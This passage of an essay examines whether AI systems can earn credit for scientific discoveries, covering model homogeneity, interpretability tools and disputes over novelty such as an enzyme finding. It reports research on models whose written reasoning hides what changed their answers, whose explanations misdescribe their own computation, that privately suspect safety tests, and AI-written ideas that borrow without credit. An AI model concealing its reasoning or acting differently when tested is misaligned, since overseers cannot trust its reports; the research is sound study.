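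It is harder to find a substitute for knowing how someone was trained. A chemist's colleagues know roughly where she worked and what she has read, while outsiders know little about what is in a model's training data, though they do know that some things are missing. Bisht and colleagues argue that models learn from published papers, which leave out tacit knowledge and most failed experiments. A model may therefore suggest a material that several laboratories have already tried and abandoned without publishing the result.

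This is a good reason to expect worse hunches from a model in a laboratory science, but companies and laboratories could fix part of it. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Paul Raccuglia and other chemists trained a model on their own unpublished failures. The model then chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds better than experienced chemists did, so some of what looks like a chemist's instinct may already be recorded in old notebooks.

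### The hypothesis hivemind

The worry that AI systems all think alike is harder to answer. Scientists train in different places, read different papers and often dislike one another's theories, so their hunches are partly independent. One may see what another misses, and if several reach the same idea separately, that is a small piece of evidence for it. Thousands of AI agents may run on copies of one model, so they may all miss the same things, and their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among scientists.

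Using models from several companies might help. Bisht and colleagues tested this in an experiment they call the hypothesis hivemind. They gave 102 papers to 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. Fifty of the papers were from a workshop on AI for materials science and 52 were from the journal *PLOS Biology*.

The models did two tasks. In one, they read a summary of a paper's experiments and had to work out the hypothesis behind them. This task has a right answer, so the models' answers should be similar. In the other, they read the full paper and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond it, where many answers would be reasonable. Each model did each task ten times per paper, which gave 24,480 hypotheses.

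To compare them, the researchers used a program that turns text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. For new hypotheses about the same materials paper, the average similarity was 0.72 between two answers from one model and 0.64 between answers from different companies' models. For biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Hypotheses about different papers scored only 0.39 and 0.30, so the program did distinguish between scientific texts.

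The researchers also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of hypotheses contains, using a measure called the Vendi score. Two unrelated hypotheses score 2, and two identical ones score 1. For a pair with similarity s, the calculation uses the numbers a = (1 + s)/2 and b = (1 − s)/2. With s = 0.64, a is 0.82 and b is 0.18, so:

Vendi score = e^(−a ln a − b ln b) ≈ 1.6

Two hypotheses that similar therefore count as about 1.6 ideas. The same method gives these averages for sets of ten:

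| Ten hypotheses from | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, about one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, about one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Models answering about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Asking ten models instead of one adds less than one idea, so a laboratory that consults several companies' models for a range of opinions gets much less variety than it might think.

The experiment doesn't show that scientists would do better, because it had no human comparison group. Ten chemists who read the same paper might also come up with about three ideas between them. The prompt required a single sentence based on a gap or open question in the paper, which pushes everyone towards the gaps already named in it. The measure is also crude. The program would probably rate "this protein speeds up healing" and "this protein slows down healing" as very similar, though a biologist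 would consider them rival hypotheses.

Bisht and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models now available, and they ran many of the models they did test on a low reasoning setting. Evans found a wider range of ideas from models that reasoned at length, so agents that search and experiment for hours might differ more than these models did. Bisht and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from training models to give answers people prefer, but they didn't compare the models with versions that lacked this training.

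Human scientists also have shared blind spots. In 1982, Daniel Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted rule of crystallography said no crystal could produce. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery. Nearly the whole field was wrong, but one person in it took the pattern seriously. Bisht and colleagues think a model would probably have discarded the observation because it contradicted the literature. This is a guess. The agent that found ART did follow up repeats that nobody had asked about, although they were only unexpected and not supposedly impossible like Shechtman's pattern.

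The difference may also shrink as scientists use AI. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers that found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, while the range of topics scientists study narrows by 4.6%. If everyone in a field asks the same few models what to work on, their hunches will stop being independent too.

Shared blind spots are a good reason not to treat agreement between models as confirmation, and to keep people and other methods involved in choosing what to study. But they give us little reason to deny a model credit for an idea it had, just as we don't take a discovery away from a scientist because her students all think the way she does.

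### How far parity goes

If human intuition is as hard to inspect as an AI's reasoning, then the fact that nobody can see how an AI got an idea is not enough reason to deny it credit. But that doesn't mean the AI has earned credit. Nobody can trace why a die landed on six either, and the die deserves no credit for the result. Anyone who wants to credit an AI still has to show what it contributed.

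People usually contribute more than a hunch. Poincaré had worked on his functions before he got on the bus, and he checked the idea afterwards. The agent that noticed the ART repeats also checked the pattern before reporting it. It has a better claim to credit than a model that makes a hundred guesses at one question and gets one right.

One could also accept the comparison and conclude instead that we give people too much credit for lucky hunches. The argument is only a reason to treat similar cases alike, whether or not we now give scientists the right amount of credit. The right amount depends partly on how much of a success is due to skill and how much to luck.

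Holding AI and human scientists to the same standard also doesn't excuse a company that chooses to hide information it could reveal, such as its prompt. Researchers can even go back through a model's calculations and look for the idea, whereas nobody could have recorded what went on in Kekulé's brain as he dreamed in front of the fire.

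## Can the model's route to an idea be examined after all?

Researchers can now read some of what happens inside a language model, and in simple cases they can change an idea before the model writes it down. Much of the worry about AI discoveries assumes that nobody can make sense of a record of a model's calculations, and that assumption is now partly out of date.

### Three kinds of transparency

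Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things a person might know about a program. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules the program uses to turn an input into an output. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in one run of the program, with particular hardware and data.

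Any one of these can be present without the others. Scientists who fly telescopes on balloons may understand their software perfectly and still get corrupted data, because cosmic rays flip bits during the flight.

Creel also notes that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. For language models, people know a lot about the first and much less about the second.

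| Kind of transparency | What developers know | What they mostly don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | How training adjusts the weights | The procedures that the model learned |
| Structural | The code that runs the model | Which weights carry out which procedure |
| Run | The prompt, the settings, the text and, if they save them, all the activations | Very little |

A single run of the model is the easiest part to examine. Humphreys once suggested that slowing a process down enough for a person to examine each step would make it transparent. Creel disagrees, because following one input to its output may tell you little about what the system would do with a different input. You could trace every neuron's response to a photograph and still not know why the network classified it correctly.

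She adds that one kind of transparency can be enough for a particular purpose. A reader needs only the record of the run to find out whether the research brief in the enzyme search mentioned repeats. But someone has to work out part of the learned algorithm to explain how the model got from a string of DNA letters to the idea that it contained a pattern.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to show that algorithm at work directly. Researchers test whether it does by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, then ask again with an added hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. A few switches happen by chance, and researchers can estimate how many by counting switches to answers that nobody hinted at. The written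 reasoning is unfaithful if it never mentions the hint and presents some other argument for C.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models mention a hint in their written reasoning when it has changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and these rates may not hold for current ones.

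The rates also depend on what counts as mentioning a hint, so a study with a strict rule and one with a lenient rule could report very different rates for the same model. *Lie to Me* (2026) strictly requires the reasoning to show that the answer depended on the hint. A model that mentions the professor and then appears to work out C independently fails. This seems right, since a passing mention can hide the hint's influence almost as well as silence. But the three language models judging the reasoning are given at most 4,000 characters of it, so a model that acknowledges the hint only after that point would also fail.

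A larger limitation of hint tests is that the model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so its answer may depend little on the written reasoning. In a long calculation, later steps use the results of earlier ones, so the answer depends more on the text. Other tests check directly whether the written steps affect the answer. For example, *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) cites a method that makes a model unlearn one of its written steps. If the answer then changes, the step probably contributed to the original answer.

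The problem with an agent's transcript is mostly in the remarks between actions. When the agent that found ART ran a program to count the repeats, the transcript showed the program and its output, so nobody had to trust the agent's description of them. But a remark about why the repeats seemed worth counting could be accurate, or it could leave out a decisive sentence in the brief.

### Asking the model afterwards

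A model's later explanation can be wrong even when it describes a valid method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

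When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method correctly gives 95, so the explanation justifies the answer, but it doesn't describe what the model did. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, and had learned to do addition separately. People in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments made a similar mistake.

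Later work suggests that models have some access to their own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted a concept in a model's activations instead of in the prompt, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. The model could not get the answer by rereading the conversation, because the concept wasn't in it. The best model detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence of real introspection, but at that rate it isn't much use to an auditor.

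*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why a model's reports might be accurate on some subjects and poor on others. It found that models can report and reason with a small set of their internal representations, while a much larger amount of processing happens automatically. If this is right, a model might accurately report that it had noticed a repeat but have no access to the processing that detected it. People seem to have a similar lack of access to the processing behind their hunches.

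Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5, the model in the enzyme search, "unusually skeptical of its own self-reports" and says that it repeatedly asked testers to check them against its internal states. This is good advice, although the scepticism is itself a self-report, and training might have produced it without giving the model any insight into its own workings.

### Changing an idea before it appears

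To check a model against its internal states, researchers need to know what those states mean. At each layer, the model represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look in these numbers for patterns, called features, that correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a protein motif. They then alter the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Without altering it, they would know only that the pattern and the behaviour occur together.

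Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, turn activations into ordinary text. Their method trains two copies of a model. One receives a list of activations, h, and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and has to rebuild the list. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version:

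error = average of ‖h − h′‖²

where h′ is the rebuilt list. A description that lets the second model recover the numbers must contain information about them. It doesn't have to be readable, but in practice it stays readable because both copies start out trained on summaries of text.

The researchers tried this on a model that was writing a couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, though the model had not written a word of the second line. To find out whether this was really a plan, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and subtracted one from the other, which gave a direction, Δ, that pointed from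 the rabbit to the mouse. Then they pushed the model that way:

new h = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push relative to the size of h. With a strong enough push, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

This worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd. Still, the researchers had found an idea and replaced it with another before the model expressed it.

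The same method sometimes reveals influences that the written reasoning leaves out. In one safety test, Claude had an opportunity to blackmail someone and declined. Its written text gave no sign that it suspected a test, but Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* quotes a description of its activations that reads "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't check such a suspicion directly, but they found that signs of it appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Hint tests couldn't have detected this, because they cover only influences that the researchers planted.

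Researchers can occasionally trace an influence back to training. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the developers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

The descriptions also contain mistakes. The description for a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions for several neighbouring word fragments. An auditor could use this method to decide what to test, but shouldn't treat a single description as an exact record of the model's thoughts.

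### Are the parts real?

Interpretability researchers disagree about which parts of a network to study. Early work found neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things, including one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, and they began training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate these concepts into features. This raised the worry that the features might come from the second network and not from the model.

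*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some reassurance by showing that sparse autoencoders of very different sizes found many of the same features. Autoencoders trained on different datasets also shared many of the features that were common in both. The tests used models that turn text into numbers so that texts can be compared, so the result may not apply to the models behind AI agents.

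Others think the original neurons can be interpreted after all. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for tangled neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in an open-weight model, then tested the descriptions. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, the team switched the neuron off and replaced its activity with a simulation based on the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair.

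Switching off neurons one at a time can still mislead researchers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. If a researcher switches off one neuron and the model's answer stays the same, the neuron may have been irrelevant, or other neurons may have had the same effect.

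### The signals in the enzyme search

In the enzyme preprint, Yoon and colleagues apply this kind of research to a scientific finding. They write that Claude's recognition of the repeats is "attributable to specific Mythos 5 internal signals that respond to repeated DNA". Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the six authors, also worked on the natural language autoencoders.

Saying that the signals respond to repeated DNA means that they are more active when repeats are present. Attributing the behaviour to them is a stronger claim, because it means that the signals caused the model to detect the pattern. The abstract doesn't mention an intervention that would establish this, such as switching the signals off.

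Researchers could test this well by giving the model the same stretch of DNA 100 times and counting how often it reports the repeats. They would then do the same with the signals switched off, and again with unrelated signals of similar strength switched off. Suppose the counts were 90, 10 and 88. The drop from 90 to 10 would show that the model relies on those signals to detect the repeats, and the 88 would show that switching off just any signals of similar strength doesn't cause such a drop. The result would be even more convincing if strengthening the signals made the model report repeats in DNA that had none.

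Even a perfect result would explain only how the model noticed the repeats. It isn't surprising that a language model has signals for repetition, since phrases often recur within a document and spotting them helps to predict the next word. The signals presumably also respond to many of the ordinary repeats in the DNA of bacteria and their viruses. They don't explain why the agent was reading the DNA beside this particular gene, or why it treated these repeats as a possible discovery. Similarly, covering a biologist's eyes would stop her from noticing the repeats, but it wouldn't show why she thought they were important.

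The transcript, and reruns with a reworded brief, can help explain why the agent looked where it did, but its judgement that the pattern mattered is harder to explain. Researchers could look for an internal representation of the repeats as new or out of place, weaken it, and see whether the agent still counted the repeats and searched the literature. If it still counted them but no longer searched the literature, the representation would explain part of the judgement.

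Investigators would have to choose carefully where to look. If an autoencoder produced 100 words about each of the search's 215.6 million tokens, the descriptions would total about 21.6 billion words for just one layer of the model. Other agents could search the descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that auditing agents were better at tracing the cause of a model's bad behaviour when they had access to the method. Outsiders can't use the method on Mythos 5, but they can use it on several open-weight models, for which the researchers released their code and trained autoencoders.

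### How much explanation is enough?

An explanation of an idea can always go further back, from the signals to the weights that produce them, then to the training that set the weights, and then to the people who wrote the training text. It can reasonably stop once it predicts what would have happened if the relevant factor had been different. If a critic suspects that the brief revealed the pattern, rerunning the agents without the suspicious sentence is enough to check, without any interpretability research. A critic who suspects that the agent would have responded just as strongly to any repeat could show it some common ones.

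More explanation is needed when an opaque system determines what gets ignored. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering neural networks to sort particle collisions. Their detector records about 600 million collisions a second, and the software discards all but 100. Some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare". They could study every collision the network kept without ever finding out what it discarded. The enzyme search poses a similar problem. Researchers who knew exactly how an agent noticed ART would still know little about what the agents missed, because that depends on what the learned algorithm does in general.

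A model may also reach some ideas through concepts people don't have. Creel quotes Jenna Burrell, who traces the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between its mathematics and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Interpretability researchers usually finish by naming a feature, and they can only use names they know.

The successes so far mostly involve familiar concepts. A 2025 review in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, covers five papers that looked inside biological models and found features that match concepts such as protein motifs. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* describes a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Researchers looked inside it and found that it relied mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments. Fragment length was already a familiar concept, but its usefulness for detecting Alzheimer's was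 new. The researchers built a simpler test based on it, which also worked on a separate group of patients.

Natural language autoencoders give a rough idea of how much their descriptions miss. The researchers measure the share of variation in the activations that the rebuilt version recovers:

share recovered = 1 − (error / total variation)

The best versions reach 0.6 to 0.8, so they lose between a fifth and two fifths of the variation. Some of that is probably noise or unimportant detail. Some may be concepts the method can't put into words, and we can't tell from the score how much.

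People can learn a concept that has no name. Tigges and colleagues' tests require only that a description predict when a neuron fires. Their agents could write new text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A biologist could study DNA sequences that strongly activate an unfamiliar signal in a model, guess what they have in common, and try to sort new sequences as the model does. If she succeeded, she would have learned the model's concept and could name it.

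This approach would reach its limit with a pattern that nobody could learn from it, perhaps because the pattern depends on thousands of weak correlations at once. Researchers could describe such a pattern accurately without anyone understanding it. They could still switch the signal off and see which discoveries the agent no longer made.

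## How can anyone tell whether the idea was new?

Even a complete account of a model's computations wouldn't show that its idea was new, because somebody else may have had the same idea first. Checking the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by hand shows that it works, but not whether a forgotten paper contains the same map, or whether the model learned the map from that paper. To find out, one has to investigate where the idea came from.

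### New to whom?

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden separated two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically new if the person who has it never had it before, and historically new if nobody did. Every historically new idea is also new to its thinker, but the reverse is not true. If a child works out for herself that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the idea is new only to her.

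A critic can prove that an idea is not historically new by finding a single earlier example, without knowing anything about the model. Judging whether the idea was new to the model requires knowing what was in its training data and what the agent read during the session.

When someone else did have the idea first, the model may have arrived at it in several ways:

| What happened | New to the model? | Evidence that would show it |
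|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery: the model reached the idea without having met it | Yes | The idea is absent from the training data and the session |
| Unacknowledged retrieval: the model met the idea in training and produced it without its source | No | The training data contain the source, and the model knows details that only the source could supply |
| Copying: the agent had the source open and presented the idea without credit | No | The transcript |

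An honest person can remember an idea and believe it is new, which psychologists call cryptomnesia. In 1891, eleven-year-old Helen Keller wrote a story called "The Frost King" as a birthday present for the head of a school for the blind. It closely resembled a published story by Margaret Canby, which someone had apparently read to Keller years earlier. Keller was sure she had made it up. Sincerity is therefore poor evidence of originality. A model's statement that an idea was not in its training data is even weaker evidence, because the model has no list of that data.

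Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to show that one has rediscovered a published idea independently. In a copyright case over song lyrics, Anthropic argued that building a general-purpose model required it to collect essentially all publicly available text, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). Hardy could believe that Ramanujan had found known formulas for himself, because a clerk in Madras had access to few mathematics books. That reasoning doesn't apply to a language model. It won't have retained everything it was trained on, but any published result it produces could have come from memory.

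### The Copenhagen claim

The dispute over ART, the enzyme system that Claude agents reported in September 2026, is about an idea nobody had published. Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) summarises that report. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and his team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons". He says the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team also regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with them. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan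 biyolog* (2026) puts this use at three years. Recul reports that Mestre also kept dissertation drafts and analyses of the enzymes on a private Claude account.

He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. In October he told CNN that the two groups had made "essentially the same finding". But he doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and he says he can't show that the company used it. He now finds it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He has nevertheless stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

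Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists have no access to them.

The point about published work doesn't contradict Mestre, whose team had published nothing. ART could be new to the scientific literature, as Anthropic believes, without being new in Boden's historical sense. Scientists normally give priority to whoever publishes first, partly because other people can check a publication but not a memory.

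The denial about training addresses his question, but outsiders have to take it on trust, and its scope is unclear. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats from users who permit it. The denial could therefore mean that the company has never trained on such chats, or only that it didn't use them to train the model in the enzyme search. It would be much more useful if Anthropic named the model and explained what happened to chats from accounts like Mestre's.

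| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself | Established, and Anthropic says so in its announcement |
| Nobody had published the whole ART system | Probably true. Anthropic knows of no such paper, and neither side has pointed to one |
| Mestre's team already knew about the repeats | Alleged. Dated files could prove it, but outsiders can't yet compare the two findings |
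| His team gave Claude unpublished work on the enzymes | Alleged. The account's records could confirm it |
| Anthropic trained a model on that work | Mestre raised the possibility and the company denies it. There is no public evidence that settles it |
| Anthropic's biologists read his conversations | The company denies that they could, and Mestre doesn't allege deliberate taking |

Bot Mutiny also reports that Dario Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar to ART in some ways. That earlier work is relevant to how surprising the agents' find was, but not to whether they got it from Mestre.

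### How suspicious is a match?

If the repeats are easy to spot, two groups could easily have found them separately. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". That counts against ART's historical novelty, but it also means a leak is less needed to explain the coincidence.

The probability of a leak depends heavily on how likely a model would be to find ART without Mestre's material. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before hearing of the match we put the odds that the material had reached the model at 1 to 20, and that a model trained on it would have a 90% chance of reporting ART. If a model without the material would have had a 30% chance, the match is three times as likely with the leak, so the odds rise to 3 to 20, a probability of about 13%. If a model without it would have had only a 1% chance, the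 match multiplies the odds by 90, and the probability rises to about 82%.

Researchers could estimate how likely a match was without the leak by giving the same search to an older model whose training ended before Mestre's team told Claude about the repeats. If the older model also found ART, the leak would not be needed to explain the match. If it didn't, we would learn less, because older models are also worse at biology.

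The transcripts give some support to Anthropic's account. If the agent spotted the repeats in the DNA itself, as Yoon and colleagues report, it didn't need Mestre's work to see them. But his work could have influenced the search earlier, by making the model more inclined to look beside the reverse transcriptases of jumbo phages. That influence might not appear in the transcript.

Arbitrary details are much better evidence than accurate ones that a model's training data included the earlier finding. Two people who look at the same DNA will both describe units of about 200 letters, so a matching description can't show where the idea came from. But nobody could get the word "jumbotrons" from a DNA sequence. If the model behind the search linked that word to these enzymes without access to the web, something from the Copenhagen team had probably reached its training data. If it didn't make that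 link, its training data might still have included the finding without the nickname. The test also works only on models trained before newspapers printed the word in September 2026.

### What Google's co-scientist was given

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had a similar shock in early 2025. His laboratory had spent about a decade answering a question, and the answer was not yet public. When the laboratory put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, an earlier version of the system that later picked drugs for liver fibrosis, the system proposed the same answer. Penadés wrote to Google to ask whether the company had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't.

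The question was about genetic elements called cf-PICIs, which sit in the DNA of bacteria and spread from cell to cell. Each one makes its own protein shell but has to take a tail from a phage to get into a new cell. Tails usually fit only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that nearly identical elements turned up in very different species.

The researchers gave the system a short description of the problem and some relevant papers. After two days it returned five ranked hypotheses. The top one was that the elements can use tails from many different phages, which was what the laboratory had found. Penadés told the BBC that the other four also made sense, and that his team was now working on one it had never thought of.

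New Scientist then reported that the system had a substantial head start, because the material it received included a 2023 paper from the same laboratory on how these elements steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought that an element could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the shells could also leave the cell and join loose tails outside it, including tails that fit other species. Penadés said that the pieces were already in print and that the system had put them together.

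The system had to take one step beyond a paper it had been given. This was a real step, since the researchers who wrote the paper hadn't taken it at first. But we can't tell from the answer how the system did it. It may have considered the assumption that the tails came from the same cell and rejected it, or it may have avoided the researchers' mistake only because it overlooked that assumption.

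In Boden's terms, the top hypothesis was probably new to the system but not to history, because the laboratory already had it. This is about as good as evidence of independent rediscovery gets, and it is better than the evidence about ART, because the people who ran the test knew what they had given the system and what they had withheld. But they also chose the question, and by 2025 they knew that it had an answer and which papers were relevant, which a scientist starting in an open field would not know.

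### Lost answers to Erdős's problems

An idea can seem new because nobody has searched the literature thoroughly enough. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. Bloom's site lists a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the answers.

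The model had searched the literature and found existing papers, and a person mistakenly described the result as a solution to an open problem. Opacity did not cause this mistake. Finding the papers was still useful, because a specialist who maintained a list of these problems had missed them.

AI systems soon began solving some of the problems themselves. In January 2026, people using GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, obtained a solution to problem 728 that Terence Tao described as more or less autonomous. The same month, Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities published *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, which tested a model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team settled the status of 13. The model produced apparently new solutions to five, and the other eight already had solutions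 in the literature. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard, and they warned of "subconscious plagiarism" by AI.

The Jacobian counterexample, which came six months later, is a much safer case for novelty. Mathematicians had worked on that conjecture for decades, and a published counterexample would have been famous. The answer to an obscure problem, however, may already be in a paper that almost nobody has read. Claims of novelty are therefore easiest to believe for the results that the most people have looked for. Novelty is harder to establish for ART, because few laboratories study the enzymes and those that do may not have published what they know.

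However, a problem's fame helps show only that the main result is new. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* mentions that after OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved a million-dollar problem in mathematics, a mathematician accused the models of using some of his work without credit. OpenAI and the mathematician could both be right, because a theorem can be new even when a key step in its proof isn't. Citations are meant to show which steps came from earlier work.

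### Asking experts to hunt for the source

Reviewers usually judge novelty by whether an idea seems new to them. Language models do well on this test. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), more than a hundred researchers in language technology wrote research ideas or reviewed them blind, and the reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas.

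Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 expert researchers to look for existing work that resembled each of 50 research documents written by AI systems. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) either paraphrased an earlier paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these cases with the people who wrote the source papers. The other 38 documents resembled existing work to varying degrees, and only a small fraction seemed completely new.

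The plagiarised documents didn't credit their sources, and they passed the novelty checks built into the systems that wrote them. Automated plagiarism detectors also did badly in separate tests. They are good at finding shared wording, but a model can describe someone else's method in entirely new sentences.

With only 50 documents, the true rate could be from about 14% to 37%. Today's models may borrow less, or may borrow in ways that are harder to detect. The figure also doesn't show that AI is worse than people, since an expert who searched would find similar earlier work for many human proposals too. The comparison with Si and colleagues is more useful. Reviewers who only rate an idea may call it original because they haven't read the paper it came from, which they sometimes find when they search for it.

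A clean search still leaves room for doubt. Take the DeepMind figure as a rough starting point, so that 8 in 13 apparent solutions to obscure problems (62%) have a precedent. Suppose an expert would find 80% of those precedents. The chance that a result has a precedent even though the expert found none is:

(0.62 × 0.2) / (0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38) ≈ 25%

A second expert who searched independently and found nothing would lower this to about 6%. But two experts in the same field tend to read the same journals, and both will miss a paper in a language that neither reads. Agents can help because they can search far more widely, as GPT-5 did for Bloom's list.

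### Dates and training data

An expert search can show that an idea was already in print, but not whether the model had been exposed to it. A model's training cut-off, the date of the latest material in its training data, can sometimes rule out exposure. If a paper was published after the cut-off, the model can't have learned the idea from the published version during training. The model could still have been exposed to the idea if the agent could search the web, if the developer added newer data later, or if the researchers had already posted a preprint or given a talk. The cut-off doesn't help with unpublished work like Mestre's, which has no publication date to compare it with.

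Searching the training data is more direct, where developers allow it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models, and its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in that data that match a model's output word for word. For other models, outsiders can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data, but *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that such methods mostly did little better than guessing.

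The search is easier in biology when the discovery is a sequence, because standard software can find a sequence's closest relatives even when many letters differ. People can still disagree about what the similarity means. In 2025, Samuel King and colleagues used a language model trained on genomes to generate new bacteriophages. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) argues that the phages weren't really novel. The post compares the project to training a model further on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then giving it the opening line and being impressed when it writes about an albatross.

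Because the training data is known, other people can assess what would otherwise be a vague suspicion. They can measure how far each phage is from its nearest relative in the training set, then argue about how great that distance must be for the phage to count as new. Nobody outside Anthropic can make this comparison for ART.

### Keeping an answer back

The co-scientist test avoided most of these problems because the answer wasn't available to learn. Other laboratories could copy it by giving an agent their question before they publish the result, along with only the papers that existed when they started work, and recording what it proposes. One success could be due to luck or a helpful prompt, and we are more likely to hear about successes than failures. If fifty laboratories agreed in advance to report every outcome, their results would give a meaningful success rate. They would need to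 use a system whose operator doesn't train on the conversations, or the test would leak the answers.

Scientists can also protect themselves against disputes like Mestre's. In 1676, Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*, and revealed two years later that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). The anagram established that he had the idea in 1676 without revealing it. The modern equivalent is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the contents. If a team publicly posts the hash of a draft, it can release the draft years later and prove that the text existed when the hash was posted.

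If Mestre's team had done this in 2025, it could now prove that it knew about the repeats before Anthropic's agents reported them. A hash wouldn't show whether Claude had learned about the repeats from his team. Someone would have to inspect Anthropic's training records to find that out.

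## Can a system earn credit if nobody can see how it got the idea?

Even if Anthropic could prove that nothing from Mestre's team reached its model, it would still be unclear who discovered ART. One agent noticed the repeats, other agents reviewed its work, six researchers wrote the paper, and many more people built the model. Philosophers disagree about how to identify the discoverer in a group like this, and some think it is a mistake to try.

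### One discoverer or many
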